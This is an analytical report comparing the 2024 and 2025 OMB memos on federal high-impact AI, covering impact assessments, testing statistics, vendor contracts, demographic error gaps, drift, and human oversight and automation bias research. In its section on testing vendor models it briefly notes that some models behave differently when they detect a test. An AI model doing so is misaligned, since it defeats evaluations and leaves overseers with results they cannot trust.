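| Reassessment | Every year, and after any change to the model, the sensors or the permitted water level. | No, though a later reassessment could end the use |
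| Costs | $300,000 a year, against $200,000 saved on inspections. | No |
| Independent review | A dam engineer from another regional office advises keeping the full weekly walk until the software has run through a flood season. | Only if the person accepting the risk agrees |
| Risk acceptance | Signature of the regional operations manager. | Yes, if the manager refuses to sign |

Leaving any of the seven parts out would also stop deployment, at least on paper, because the assessment would be incomplete.

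The reviewer has found the main problem, which is that nobody knows how the software performs during a flood, when the dam is under the most pressure. The miss rate is also uncertain. The software missed two of 20 leaks, or 10 percent, but with so few leaks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 percent to 32 percent. The 20 also include only the leaks that engineers found.

If the manager reads the reviewer's comment, decides that a flood season is too long to wait and signs, the agency has met the 2025 requirements for the assessment. That decision would have been harder to defend under the 2024 memo, which required a written comparison of benefits and risks. The agency would have had to weigh three days' warning of most leaks against the loss of the weekly walk, and it could hardly have shown that the benefit meaningfully outweighed the risk without knowing how the software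 behaves in a flood. The reviewing office would also have had to reach its own view on that question. A determined agency could still have written a favourable comparison.

### Templates and published assessments

Labor's compliance plan has one of the more detailed federal accounts of an assessment form. Kuppa, the department's Chief AI Officer, describes an Impact Assessment Form that records the risk rating, the minimum practices that apply and how the office requesting the AI plans to follow them. The Chief AI Officer's staff first analyse the use with the people who will run it, then take their findings to the department's policy offices, including those responsible for civil rights, privacy, disability policy, procurement and law. The requesting office and the Chief AI Officer's staff both sign the finished form. If they cannot agree, the department does not authorise the use, and the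 office has to revise its plans. This gives the Chief AI Officer's staff something close to a veto, which the 2025 memo does not require.

Labor did not mention the form in its plan for the previous year, FedScoop reported. The department keeps completed forms in a "secure repository", and Langevin found that the assessment did not appear to be public. OPM also keeps its standard templates internally, in a code repository for its authorised developers, according to Ashmore. GSA plans to keep its risk assessments where its AI safety team and governance board can read them.

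There is no official count of how many completed assessments are public. Neither memo requires agencies to publish them, and the inventory does not show whether they have. Two of OMB's nine risk-management questions, both multiple choice, cover whether the agency has completed an assessment and whether an independent review has taken place. In a third, agencies describe the potential impacts in their own words. The inventory has a field for a link to a system's privacy impact assessment, but not to its AI impact assessment. It also omits the reviewer's comments and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

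Governments elsewhere have published at least their blank forms or the instructions for them. The North Carolina Office of Privacy and Data Protection's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2026) is a standard template with a scoring rubric. State agencies must use it before they deploy an AI system and again while the system is running. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) has published guidance on each of the 12 sections of its assessment tool. A blank form shows outsiders which questions officials have to answer, but not how well they answer them.

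### Paperwork or responsibility

Impact assessments can easily become a formality. By the time staff complete one, the agency may already have paid for the system and promised results, so they have good reason to write whatever lets the project continue. The 2025 memo also says that risk management should be proportionate to the expected risk, which is reasonable, but a busy office could use it to justify a thin assessment.

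The clearest evidence for this worry is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to photograph people and search for their faces in government records. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using the app in the field while still working on its impact assessment. According to the agency's inventory entry, it had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. The April deadline had not passed, but an assessment that comes after deployment cannot inform the decision to deploy. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* reported that officials had also treated a short preliminary privacy form as enough to deploy and expand the app, although departmental policy called for a full privacy assessment.

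Some agencies also lack capacity, and an agency that struggles to set up a review is unlikely to carry out a thorough one. Langevin contrasts Labor with the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small justice agency whose AI governance body was still working out its procedures. Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies.

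One argument for assessments is that they make a particular person responsible. A manager who has to sign below a reviewer's warning about floods cannot later claim not to have known about it, and may ask for another month of testing before signing. An assessment can also stop a project if the agency's rules give it that power, as Labor's do. OPM's governance board can suspend a non-compliant system's authorisation to run. After the April 2026 deadline, a Labor spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had "paused or discontinued" any use that did not meet federal standards, but did not say whether an assessment had led to any of these decisions.

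Some evidence suggests that assessments can also help earlier in a project. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) describes a trial in which eight AI practitioners at a large technology company and five compliance experts considered a report on an AI meeting assistant. They expected to use the template to guide design as well as to show compliance before launch. But the study was small and didn't measure whether the template changed a product.

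The evidence so far supports the worry about paperwork more than the reply to it. Mobile Fortify is a documented case of deployment before assessment, while the evidence for the reply consists mostly of agencies' descriptions of their own procedures. The signature is still useful, but the signer would face more pressure if people outside the project could see it. OMB could require a written answer to each of the reviewer's concerns and publish the assessments with sensitive details removed. The manager at the dam would then have to explain to the people living downstream why the software did not need to go through a flood season first.

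## Testing before and after deployment

Agencies have to rely on tests for most of what they write about errors and benefits in an impact assessment. Both memos require agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it and to keep checking it afterwards, but neither specifies how good the results have to be. Each agency has to set its own passing standard, often for a vendor's proprietary product.

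### What each memo asks for

Under Young's 2024 memo, agencies had to test the AI, and any components that relied on it, in conditions that matched real use "as closely as possible". Testers were supposed to follow best practice in their own field and take account of feedback from operators, reviewers and the people the system affected. An agency was not supposed to use the AI unless the results showed that it would achieve its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks. OMB encouraged agencies to run the last stage of testing as a pilot or limited release, with close monitoring.

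Vought's 2025 memo covers the same subject in one sentence, which requires agencies to develop tests and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the expected benefits. That sentence does not mention test conditions or operator feedback, or link a bad result to a decision not to deploy. Elsewhere, the memo requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but does not define that level. It mentions testing "in real-world conditions" only among the practices it encourages, where practicable, when agencies buy AI.

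The 2024 wording would have pushed the agency to find readings from frosts and floods to test the dam's leak-detection software, and to have its engineers try the software on their rounds. Under the 2025 wording, the agency could replay ten years of stored readings and write that it expects similar outcomes in service. A careful agency would run the same tests under either memo, but a reviewer demanding the flood data would find much less to cite in the 2025 memo than in the 2024 one.

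### The missing pass mark

There is a decent case for leaving out a number. A voice bot that misroutes one call in a hundred is a nuisance, while a spillway controller that opens the gates at the wrong moment once in a hundred operations could kill people. No single limit fits both, so the agency has to decide:

- which errors to count, since a missed leak and a false alarm have very different costs;
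- which cases to test on, and how many;
- what to compare the AI with, such as the existing process or an expert working alone;
- what result is good enough, and who has the authority to say so.

The choice of measure, sample or threshold can make a weak system look strong. Leaks are rare, so leak-detection software that never flagged anything would be "accurate" on nearly every day of the year. An official who sees the results before setting the threshold can set it just below them. OMB could have prevented this with little extra work by making agencies write down all three choices before testing began, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

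Agencies also need some statistics to interpret a good result. The systems in the next two illustrations are invented.

### Illustration 1: 300 tests without a failure

If an agency tests a system 300 times and it never fails, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. A system with a 1 percent failure rate has a 99 percent chance of passing each test, and about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the agency can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. If it then used the system 100,000 times, it could see about 1,000 failures.

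By the statistical rule of three, if *n* tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible failures in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the agency drew them at random from the conditions of real use. Three hundred readings from one dry summer provide almost no evidence about a flood. Asking a chatbot the same question in 300 slightly different ways is closer to one test than to 300.

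A system that could kill someone each time it fails needs more testing even after 300 tests without a failure, though that many may be enough for a tool that sorts routine mail.

### Illustration 2: 100,000 face searches

Suppose officers photograph 100,000 people and search for each face in a database of wanted people. The system finds the right record for 95 percent of the people who are in the database and returns a false match for 0.1 percent of those who are not. An officer looking at a match needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on these two rates and on how many of the people searched are in the database.

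| | 1% of those searched are in the database | 0.1% of those searched are in the database |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct matches | 950 | 95 |
| People not in the database | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| False matches | 99 | about 100 |
| Share of matches that are right | about 91% | about 49% |

The software is the same in both columns, but wanted people are a tenth as common in the second. The system therefore finds a tenth as many of them, while the number of false matches barely changes. As a result, more than half of the matches in the second column are false.

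A laboratory test can easily hide this problem. If half the people in a test set were in the database, 99.9 percent of the matches would be right, and the agency might expect the same on the street. The size of the database also matters, because every extra face is another chance of a false match. An agency that measures a false match rate against ten thousand photos cannot assume the same rate when it searches ten million. If agencies followed the 2024 requirement to test in conditions close to real use, it would address both problems.

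### Testing a model from the outside

Agencies buy much of their AI from vendors and often cannot see the source code, the model or the training data. Both memos say, in almost identical words, that an agency without this access must test the AI another way, such as by sending queries to the service and observing the outputs, or by giving test data to the vendor and getting the results back.

An agency that tests a model by sending it queries can choose hard cases, repeat them and check the outputs against answers it already knows. But it learns only about the situations it thought to try, and a vendor that logs the queries will have a copy of the test. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

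If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust a company that wants to make a sale. The agency can at least withhold the correct answers and score the results itself. It can also hold back some test cases and run them later through the live service to see whether the scores agree.

With either method, test data can leak into training. A model that has seen the test cases can do well on them without having learned anything useful about new ones. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of new cases right, but half of the agency's test cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 90 percent, so its error rate will appear to be half its true rate.

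Both memos warn that a model trained on test data can learn "spurious correlations" that make it look accurate in tests but harm its performance in service. The 2024 memo told agencies to ensure, as appropriate, that developers were not training directly on test data, including data the agency itself had shared or released. The 2025 memo lists this check as an encouraged practice.

Keeping test data private conflicts somewhat with another part of the 2025 memo, which promotes sharing and publishing government data. Once an agency publishes inspection records, any developer can train on them, even unknowingly by collecting text from the whole web. Agencies can do both if they publish old test sets and collect new, private cases for each round of testing.

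The federal standards institute, NIST, avoids most of these problems in its tests of face recognition. Developers submit their algorithms as compiled software, which keeps the source code secret. NIST then runs the software on its own computers, using photos that the developers have not seen. Most agencies do not have the staff, hardware and large private photo collections needed to do this. The vendor must also hand over a copy of the software, and the companies that sell the largest language models usually offer them only as an online service.

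### What contracts add

An agency's right to test a product depends largely on the contract. OMB has issued two memos on buying AI. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) announced the first, M-24-18, in October 2024 to accompany that year's memo on AI use. OMB released the second, M-25-22, titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), on the same day as the 2025 memo on AI use. M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 and covers solicitations issued after October 1, 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

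Both procurement memos rely on the main memos for their testing standards, as Friedler and Selbst point out. M-24-18 directed agencies to ensure that the AI they bought complied with the 2024 practices if it affected rights or safety. Under M-25-22, contracts must ensure compliance with the practices for high-impact uses. Agencies should also secure the ability to monitor a product throughout the contract and have vendors give notice before adding AI features. These provisions give a contracting officer grounds to demand test access, but the officer still has to negotiate the details with each vendor. Older contracts may have no terms on test access.

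In 2026 GSA, the government's purchasing agency, wrote standard terms for one kind of AI. Its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, took effect on October 19 after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Three of its terms bear on testing, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported:

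- The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.
- The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the outputs worse or less truthful.

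The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A vendor therefore should not be able to use its standard customer agreement to forbid a test that the clause allows. If compliance depends on how the agency sets up the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability.

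Agencies get less help with the documents they need for an impact assessment. The first draft, from March, would have required contractors to provide, on request, information on known biases and other data for government impact assessments (Holland & Knight, 2026). After industry objected, the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause lets the government request documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", a term from a 2025 executive order that restricts which models agencies may buy. GSA removed the list of those principles from the clause, so a contractor may not know which tests the government means.

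Reactions to the final version were mostly favourable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement on the drafts. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the government should evaluate models for bias, but that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Testers can count wrong answers to factual questions, but if they disagree about what is ideological, they will give the same model different scores.

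The larger gap is that the clause covers only government purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It would normally exclude face-matching systems, models that read dam sensors, and the Care Assessment Needs score at Veterans Affairs, even if a vendor supplied the score. Access to many of the systems that can most directly injure someone still depends on what each agency negotiates.

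### Two tests at Veterans Affairs

Neither memo requires agencies to publish test results, so the best-documented federal tests are mostly research studies, several of which predate the memos. One study at Veterans Affairs tested whether a clinical model could predict harm, and another tested whether patients did better once clinicians used a model.

Tomašev, Glorot, Rae and colleagues (2019) tested a warning system for acute kidney injury, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of kidney function. The AI company DeepMind developed the model with Veterans Affairs, using the records of 703,782 patients. The researchers set aside a tenth of the patients and tested the model on their past records. It predicted 55.8 percent of the injuries that occurred in hospital, up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2 percent of those severe enough to need dialysis later. It gave two false alerts for every correct one.

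These results are impressive for a condition that doctors often notice late, but they don't show whether a hospital should use the system. Nobody treated a patient differently because of an alert, so the study could not measure whether earlier warnings prevented injuries or how staff would respond when two out of three alerts were false. The study was a strong test of prediction, but the 2024 memo would have required further evidence that using the system would bring the expected benefits.

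The department's suicide prevention program, REACH VET, provides evidence of that kind. Each month a statistical model estimates every patient's risk of suicide from health records and flags the 0.1 percent at highest risk. A clinician then reviews each flagged patient's care and contacts the patient. McCarthy, Cooper, Dent and colleagues (2021) evaluated the program in *JAMA Network Open*, using data on more than 170,000 veterans. They compared changes in flagged patients with changes in patients who scored just below the cut-off, and compared both with similar groups from before the program started. This design helps separate the program's effect from the tendency of people in crisis to improve with time.

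Flagged patients attended more appointments, and more of them had new safety plans. They had fewer psychiatric admissions, and the department credits the program with a 5 percent reduction in documented suicide attempts. The researchers found no difference in deaths, but suicide is rare enough, even among high-risk patients, that a study of this size could miss a modest effect.

The study measured the model and the outreach together, so it cannot show how much the model contributed. Clinicians might have achieved similar results by contacting patients chosen by a simpler rule. This limitation matters less for deciding whether to keep the program, because the department runs the two together, but it matters a great deal if another agency wants to buy the model without paying for the outreach.

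### Differences between groups

A system can perform well on average and badly for some of the people it affects. Under the 2024 memo, agencies had to assess whether the accuracy or reliability of rights-impacting AI differed significantly between demographic groups in a real-world context, and whether the model might be using other facts about people as proxies for traits such as race. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for its decisions. Agencies also had to keep monitoring for discrimination after launch.

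The 2025 memo does not require that comparison. An agency could assess and monitor for unlawful discrimination, as the memo requires, without calculating separate error rates for women or Black patients. The memo does not prevent agencies from calculating these rates, and they will find it hard to detect unlawful discrimination without them.

NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*). The photos came from federal collections, including mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. When the algorithms checked whether two photos showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. Many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces more often than white faces.

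The results also varied widely between products. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a whole database had only small differences between groups. An agency that compares products can often avoid much of the problem, but it needs the figures for each one.

In the face-search illustration, suppose 1 percent of the people searched are in the database. If the false match rate for one group is ten times higher, at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the share of that group's matches that are correct falls from about 91 percent to about 49 percent. Officers who trusted the system because of its overall record would be wrong about half the time when they relied on a match for someone from that group.

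A model's failure in a small group hardly affects its average performance. About 94 percent of the patients in the kidney study were men. Cao, Zhang, Shahinian and colleagues (2022) rebuilt key parts of the model and found that it predicted kidney injury less well in women, both among veterans and at a university hospital. Retraining it on the hospital's more balanced data largely corrected the gap there, but the gap persisted among veterans, so adding more women to the training data was evidently not a complete solution.

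Suppose such a model caught 56 percent of injuries in men and only 40 percent in women. If women made up 6 percent of cases, the overall figure would be 55 percent, and the gap would not be visible in it. A sample that is large enough overall can also be far too small for one group. Of 300 test cases, about 18 would involve women. Even if the model passed all 18, its true failure rate for women could be as high as 15 percent.

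A general duty to make these comparisons has practical problems, which agencies should address by explaining what they could not measure. Agencies do not always record race or other traits, collecting them raises privacy concerns, and a difference between small groups may be due to chance. The 2024 memo also applied the duty only to rights-impacting AI, so it did not cover systems that affected safety alone. For medical tools in particular, though, a difference in accuracy between men and women is first of all a safety problem, whatever an agency thinks about equity policy.

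### After launch

A system that passes its tests can get worse even if nobody changes it, which engineers call drift. The inputs may change, as when a dam's operator replaces old sensors with a type that gives slightly different readings. Inputs that look the same may also come to mean something else. For example, if a hospital starts ordering a blood test for every patient, a model that learned to treat the test as a sign of serious illness will start to overestimate risk.

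Vendors can also update an online language model overnight, and an agency may not learn of the change until staff notice different answers. GSA's clause only partly addresses this. The contractor must give notice when a change materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes the outputs worse, but the contractor is usually the first to judge whether it has. An update that improves the model for most customers could still make it worse at reading inspection reports, and the contractor might have no reason to report it. Seven days is also a long time for a system in constant use.

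Both memos require agencies to act after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Vought's definition is broad and sensible, because it covers changes to the conditions or purpose of the AI's use as well as updates to the AI itself. Moving the leak-detection software to a concrete dam would qualify even if the code stayed the same. But an agency often can't tell whether an update has made the old test results misleading until it repeats some of the tests. A practical solution would be for staff to run a short set of private test cases after every update, which would also detect changes that a vendor had not announced.

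The memos differ most on routine checks:

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least yearly, and after significant modifications | "Periodic", at intervals the agency chooses |
| Renewed testing | Required in every review, in a real-world context | Required "where feasible" |
| Who oversees the review | An internal authority not directly involved in development or operation | Not specified |
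| New features | Introduced gradually where possible | Not mentioned |
| What monitoring must detect | Worse performance and changes in the effect on rights and safety | Adverse impacts, unforeseen circumstances, and changes to the system, its context or its data |

The last row shows a modest improvement. In 2024, OMB listed the things that might change after deployment only in its passage on discrimination. In 2025, it kept the list and applied it to all high-impact AI. But "where feasible" gives an agency with a tight budget an easy reason to skip the tests. The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessment, which limits this freedom somewhat, though an agency could meet that requirement with an interval of three years.

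Even frequent checks can miss a serious change if each one covers too few cases. Suppose a system normally fails in 1 percent of cases, and staff check a random 300 cases each month. They expect about three failures, and they investigate if they find six or more. Chance alone will trigger about one false investigation a year. If the true failure rate doubles to 2 percent, each monthly check has about a 45 percent chance of missing the change. The agency can check more cases, or add up the results over several months and accept that it will notice the change later.

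Using a system also makes its accuracy harder to measure. If a doctor responds to a kidney alert and prevents the injury, the record shows an alert followed by no injury, which looks like a false alarm. At the dam, engineers will find fewer of the leaks that the software misses, because they visit unflagged sections less often. In both cases the agency needs independent evidence, such as inspections of randomly chosen sections that the software did not flag. Neither memo mentions this problem.

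In a preliminary memorandum in January 2026, the inspector general of Veterans Affairs found that the department's health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The office had examined two chat tools that clinicians could use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The officials responsible for the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

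General-purpose chat tools fall outside the minimum practices unless an agency classes a particular use as high-impact, so this did not necessarily breach the 2025 memo. But the department still lacks the information that monitoring is supposed to produce. For example, a doctor who notices that a draft note omits an allergy will correct it, but unless someone counts those corrections, the department cannot tell whether the latest update has made such omissions more common.

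## Human oversight, operator training and appeals

Testing misses some errors, so both memos also rely on people to catch and correct mistakes. A person can intervene before an AI output takes effect, or afterwards if someone appeals. If a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, it needs a fail-safe, an automatic mechanism that limits the harm when something goes wrong.

| When | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
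|---|---|---|
| Before the output takes effect | The agency identifies decisions and actions the AI may not take without additional human oversight | The agency ensures oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| During operation | A fail-safe wherever a person cannot practicably step in at once | A fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Afterwards | Human review and a possible remedy where practicable, for rights-impacting AI only | Human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI |

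### Oversight and fail-safes

Young's 2024 memo required agencies to decide, for each covered use, which actions the AI could not take without a person's approval. At a dam, for example, an agency might let the model adjust the spillway gates by a few centimetres but require an engineer to approve any opening large enough to flood the road below. An auditor could then check the system's logs to see whether the model had ever opened the gates that far without approval.

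Vought's 2025 memo does not require agencies to draw such a line. The word "suitable" lets them fit the oversight to the task, which is reasonable, since someone who has to approve hundreds of outputs an hour is not really checking any of them. But it gives auditors little to check against, because an agency could count a supervisor reading a monthly report as suitable oversight. Neither memo specifies how much time, information or authority the overseer needs.

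Waiting for human approval can itself be dangerous. In identical footnotes, both memos give the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, when it isn't practicable for a person to approve the activation. A system that stops an industrial robot when a worker steps into its path, for instance, could not wait for a supervisor to read an alert, because the arm would hit the worker first. The agency must still determine who is accountable for the mechanism, which could include deciding who sets its sensitivity, who may switch it off and who investigates each activation.

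The robot also has an easy fail-safe, which is to cut its power, but many systems don't. If the spillway model loses its sensor data during a flood, neither closing the gates nor opening them fully is safe. A better fail-safe might switch the gates to a simple controller that follows the water level, and call the engineer. The agency would have to design and test this long before a flood.

The 2025 wording on fail-safes is broader in that it also covers systems that a person could interrupt. But it adds the condition that fail-safes be "consistent with existing agency practices", so an agency that has never used one could argue that adding one would not meet the condition.

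### Operator training and automation bias

Both memos require agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI. Agencies must repeat the training at intervals they choose, and it must cover the particular product and how staff use it.

The 2024 memo also told agencies to combat automation bias, which it defined as a tendency to "inordinately favor" what an automated system suggests and to disregard, or fail to look for, evidence against it. It treated operators as "human-based components of the system" that had to manage risks effectively. If an operator approves everything, the agency is relying on a check that does not exist. The 2025 memo does not mention automation bias. It requires operators to be able to interpret the output, act on it and "manage associated risks", but agencies can decide whether that includes learning when to distrust the system.

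Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a system's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Errors of omission may be the greater danger with the leak-detection software at the dam, because an engineer who sees no alert for a section has no particular reason to visit it. Training that only teaches engineers to question alerts would not prevent these errors.

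Telling overseers about automation bias may not change much either. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI to make human overseers aware of the bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that companies may treat this as merely a duty to print a notice. It also warns that overseers may overcorrect and reject good advice from the AI.

Overreliance on AI can remain a substantial problem even after serious training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.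 These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for those who received the unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial could not measure whether the training helped, because every physician in it had taken the course. The course did not solve the problem, even though it was longer than what most agencies are likely to offer.

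### How often people catch AI errors

Most of the recent evidence comes from clinicians. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a government benefits office. It tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set from 53 to 100 percent.

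Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. Those with the best chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher, and even chatbots that were wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions raised scores by 8 points. But on the easy questions, which caseworkers handled best on their own, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, they scored 65 percent when every suggestion was correct, compared with 22 percent without suggestions.

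AI advice can also both help and mislead specialists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

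In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65 percent. Whether they did so depended on whether they thought a cited source supported the AI. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source backed the wrong answer. These numbers are small, but the gap is very large, and it weakens the case that showing reviewers the evidence will protect them. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

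When AI advice changed the minds of medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), it did more harm than good. The experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

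An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, produced a much bigger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

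The results differ partly because the studies used different settings and populations. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. An agency that makes officials write a justification for every override, but none for agreeing, should expect the same. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias at a rate of 3.9 percent in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point and 9.0 percent in the general public. That experiment could detect only errors of commission, so it cannot show whether the West Point group would have noticed a missing warning.

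A reviewer can also make a system worse by overturning outputs that were right. Suppose a reviewer corrects 65 percent of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct outputs:

| Per 10,000 cases | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 325 | 65 |
| New errors the reviewer adds | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 365 | 233 |

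The same reviewer removes more than a quarter of the weaker system's errors but more than doubles the stronger system's errors. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. As AI improves, reviewers have to be more selective to reduce errors. The clinical trials that *AI Consilium* reviews fit this pattern, since physicians working with an AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

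The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but at the dam a needless inspection wastes an hour, while a missed leak may kill people. For many safety systems it therefore makes sense to have reviewers who are too suspicious, as long as they can override the system only to make it more cautious.

### The case against relying on oversight

Some critics think rules on human oversight do harm even when everyone follows them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and made an argument in four steps:

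1. **Governments use oversight as a condition of permission.** An agency may use an algorithm in a serious decision as long as a person supervises it or makes the final choice.
2. **People cannot reliably do what these policies expect.** Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant, which inflated detention rates.
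3. **The rules reassure everyone anyway.** Officials and the public worry less about a flawed algorithm if a person is in charge, so agencies adopt systems that they should have repaired or rejected.
4. **The operator takes the blame.** After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, but the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

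Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it should use it at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. Green does not want to take people out of these decisions.

The second step matters most, but newer research makes it look too sweeping. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four of the others tested experts on work that resembled their own, and the studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Chanda and colleagues likewise conclude that their physicians were discerning and did not simply defer. But planted errors still misled the trained physicians in Pakistan, who were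 also experts doing familiar work.

Green accepts that better training and design can help. Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, for instance, can improve the result. But these measures may not fix the problem, because agencies often buy an algorithm that outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust use acceptable, such as a surveillance system that violates people's rights. That is right, but it concerns which uses to allow, and an agency still needs to know whether oversight works for the acceptable ones.

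The first step of Green's argument also applies less to the OMB memos than to many of the policies Green examined, because the memos do not let an agency skip testing or an impact assessment just because a person supervises the AI. It applies better to the coverage test, under which an official's independent review can take a tool outside the minimum practices. The 2025 memo requires a named official to sign for the risk, which makes it harder to put all the blame on the operator, at least inside the agency.

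None of these replies refutes a more modest version of Green's second step. An agency has to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, because the rate varies too much between tasks and people to be assumed. One way is to put cases with known AI errors into a practice version of the daily work and count how many errors the operators notice. The 2024 requirement that the human components "effectively manage risks" gave agencies a good reason to do this. The 2025 memo still requires an "assessment" of operators, but a short quiz at the end of a training course might satisfy it.

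### Notice and appeal

If the operator misses an error, the person it harms may be the next one able to spot it, because claimants know their own income and medical history. The 2025 memo requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts, "when appropriate". Agencies can use an existing appeal process and should not burden people unnecessarily.

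The 2024 version covered only rights-impacting AI but went further by requiring agencies that could not offer an appeal to create some other form of human oversight. Friedler and Selbst trace its wording to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for a human fallback when a system failed, made an error, or produced an outcome someone wanted to contest. The 2024 memo kept the fallback only for people who contested a decision, so the process still depended on someone noticing a problem and complaining.

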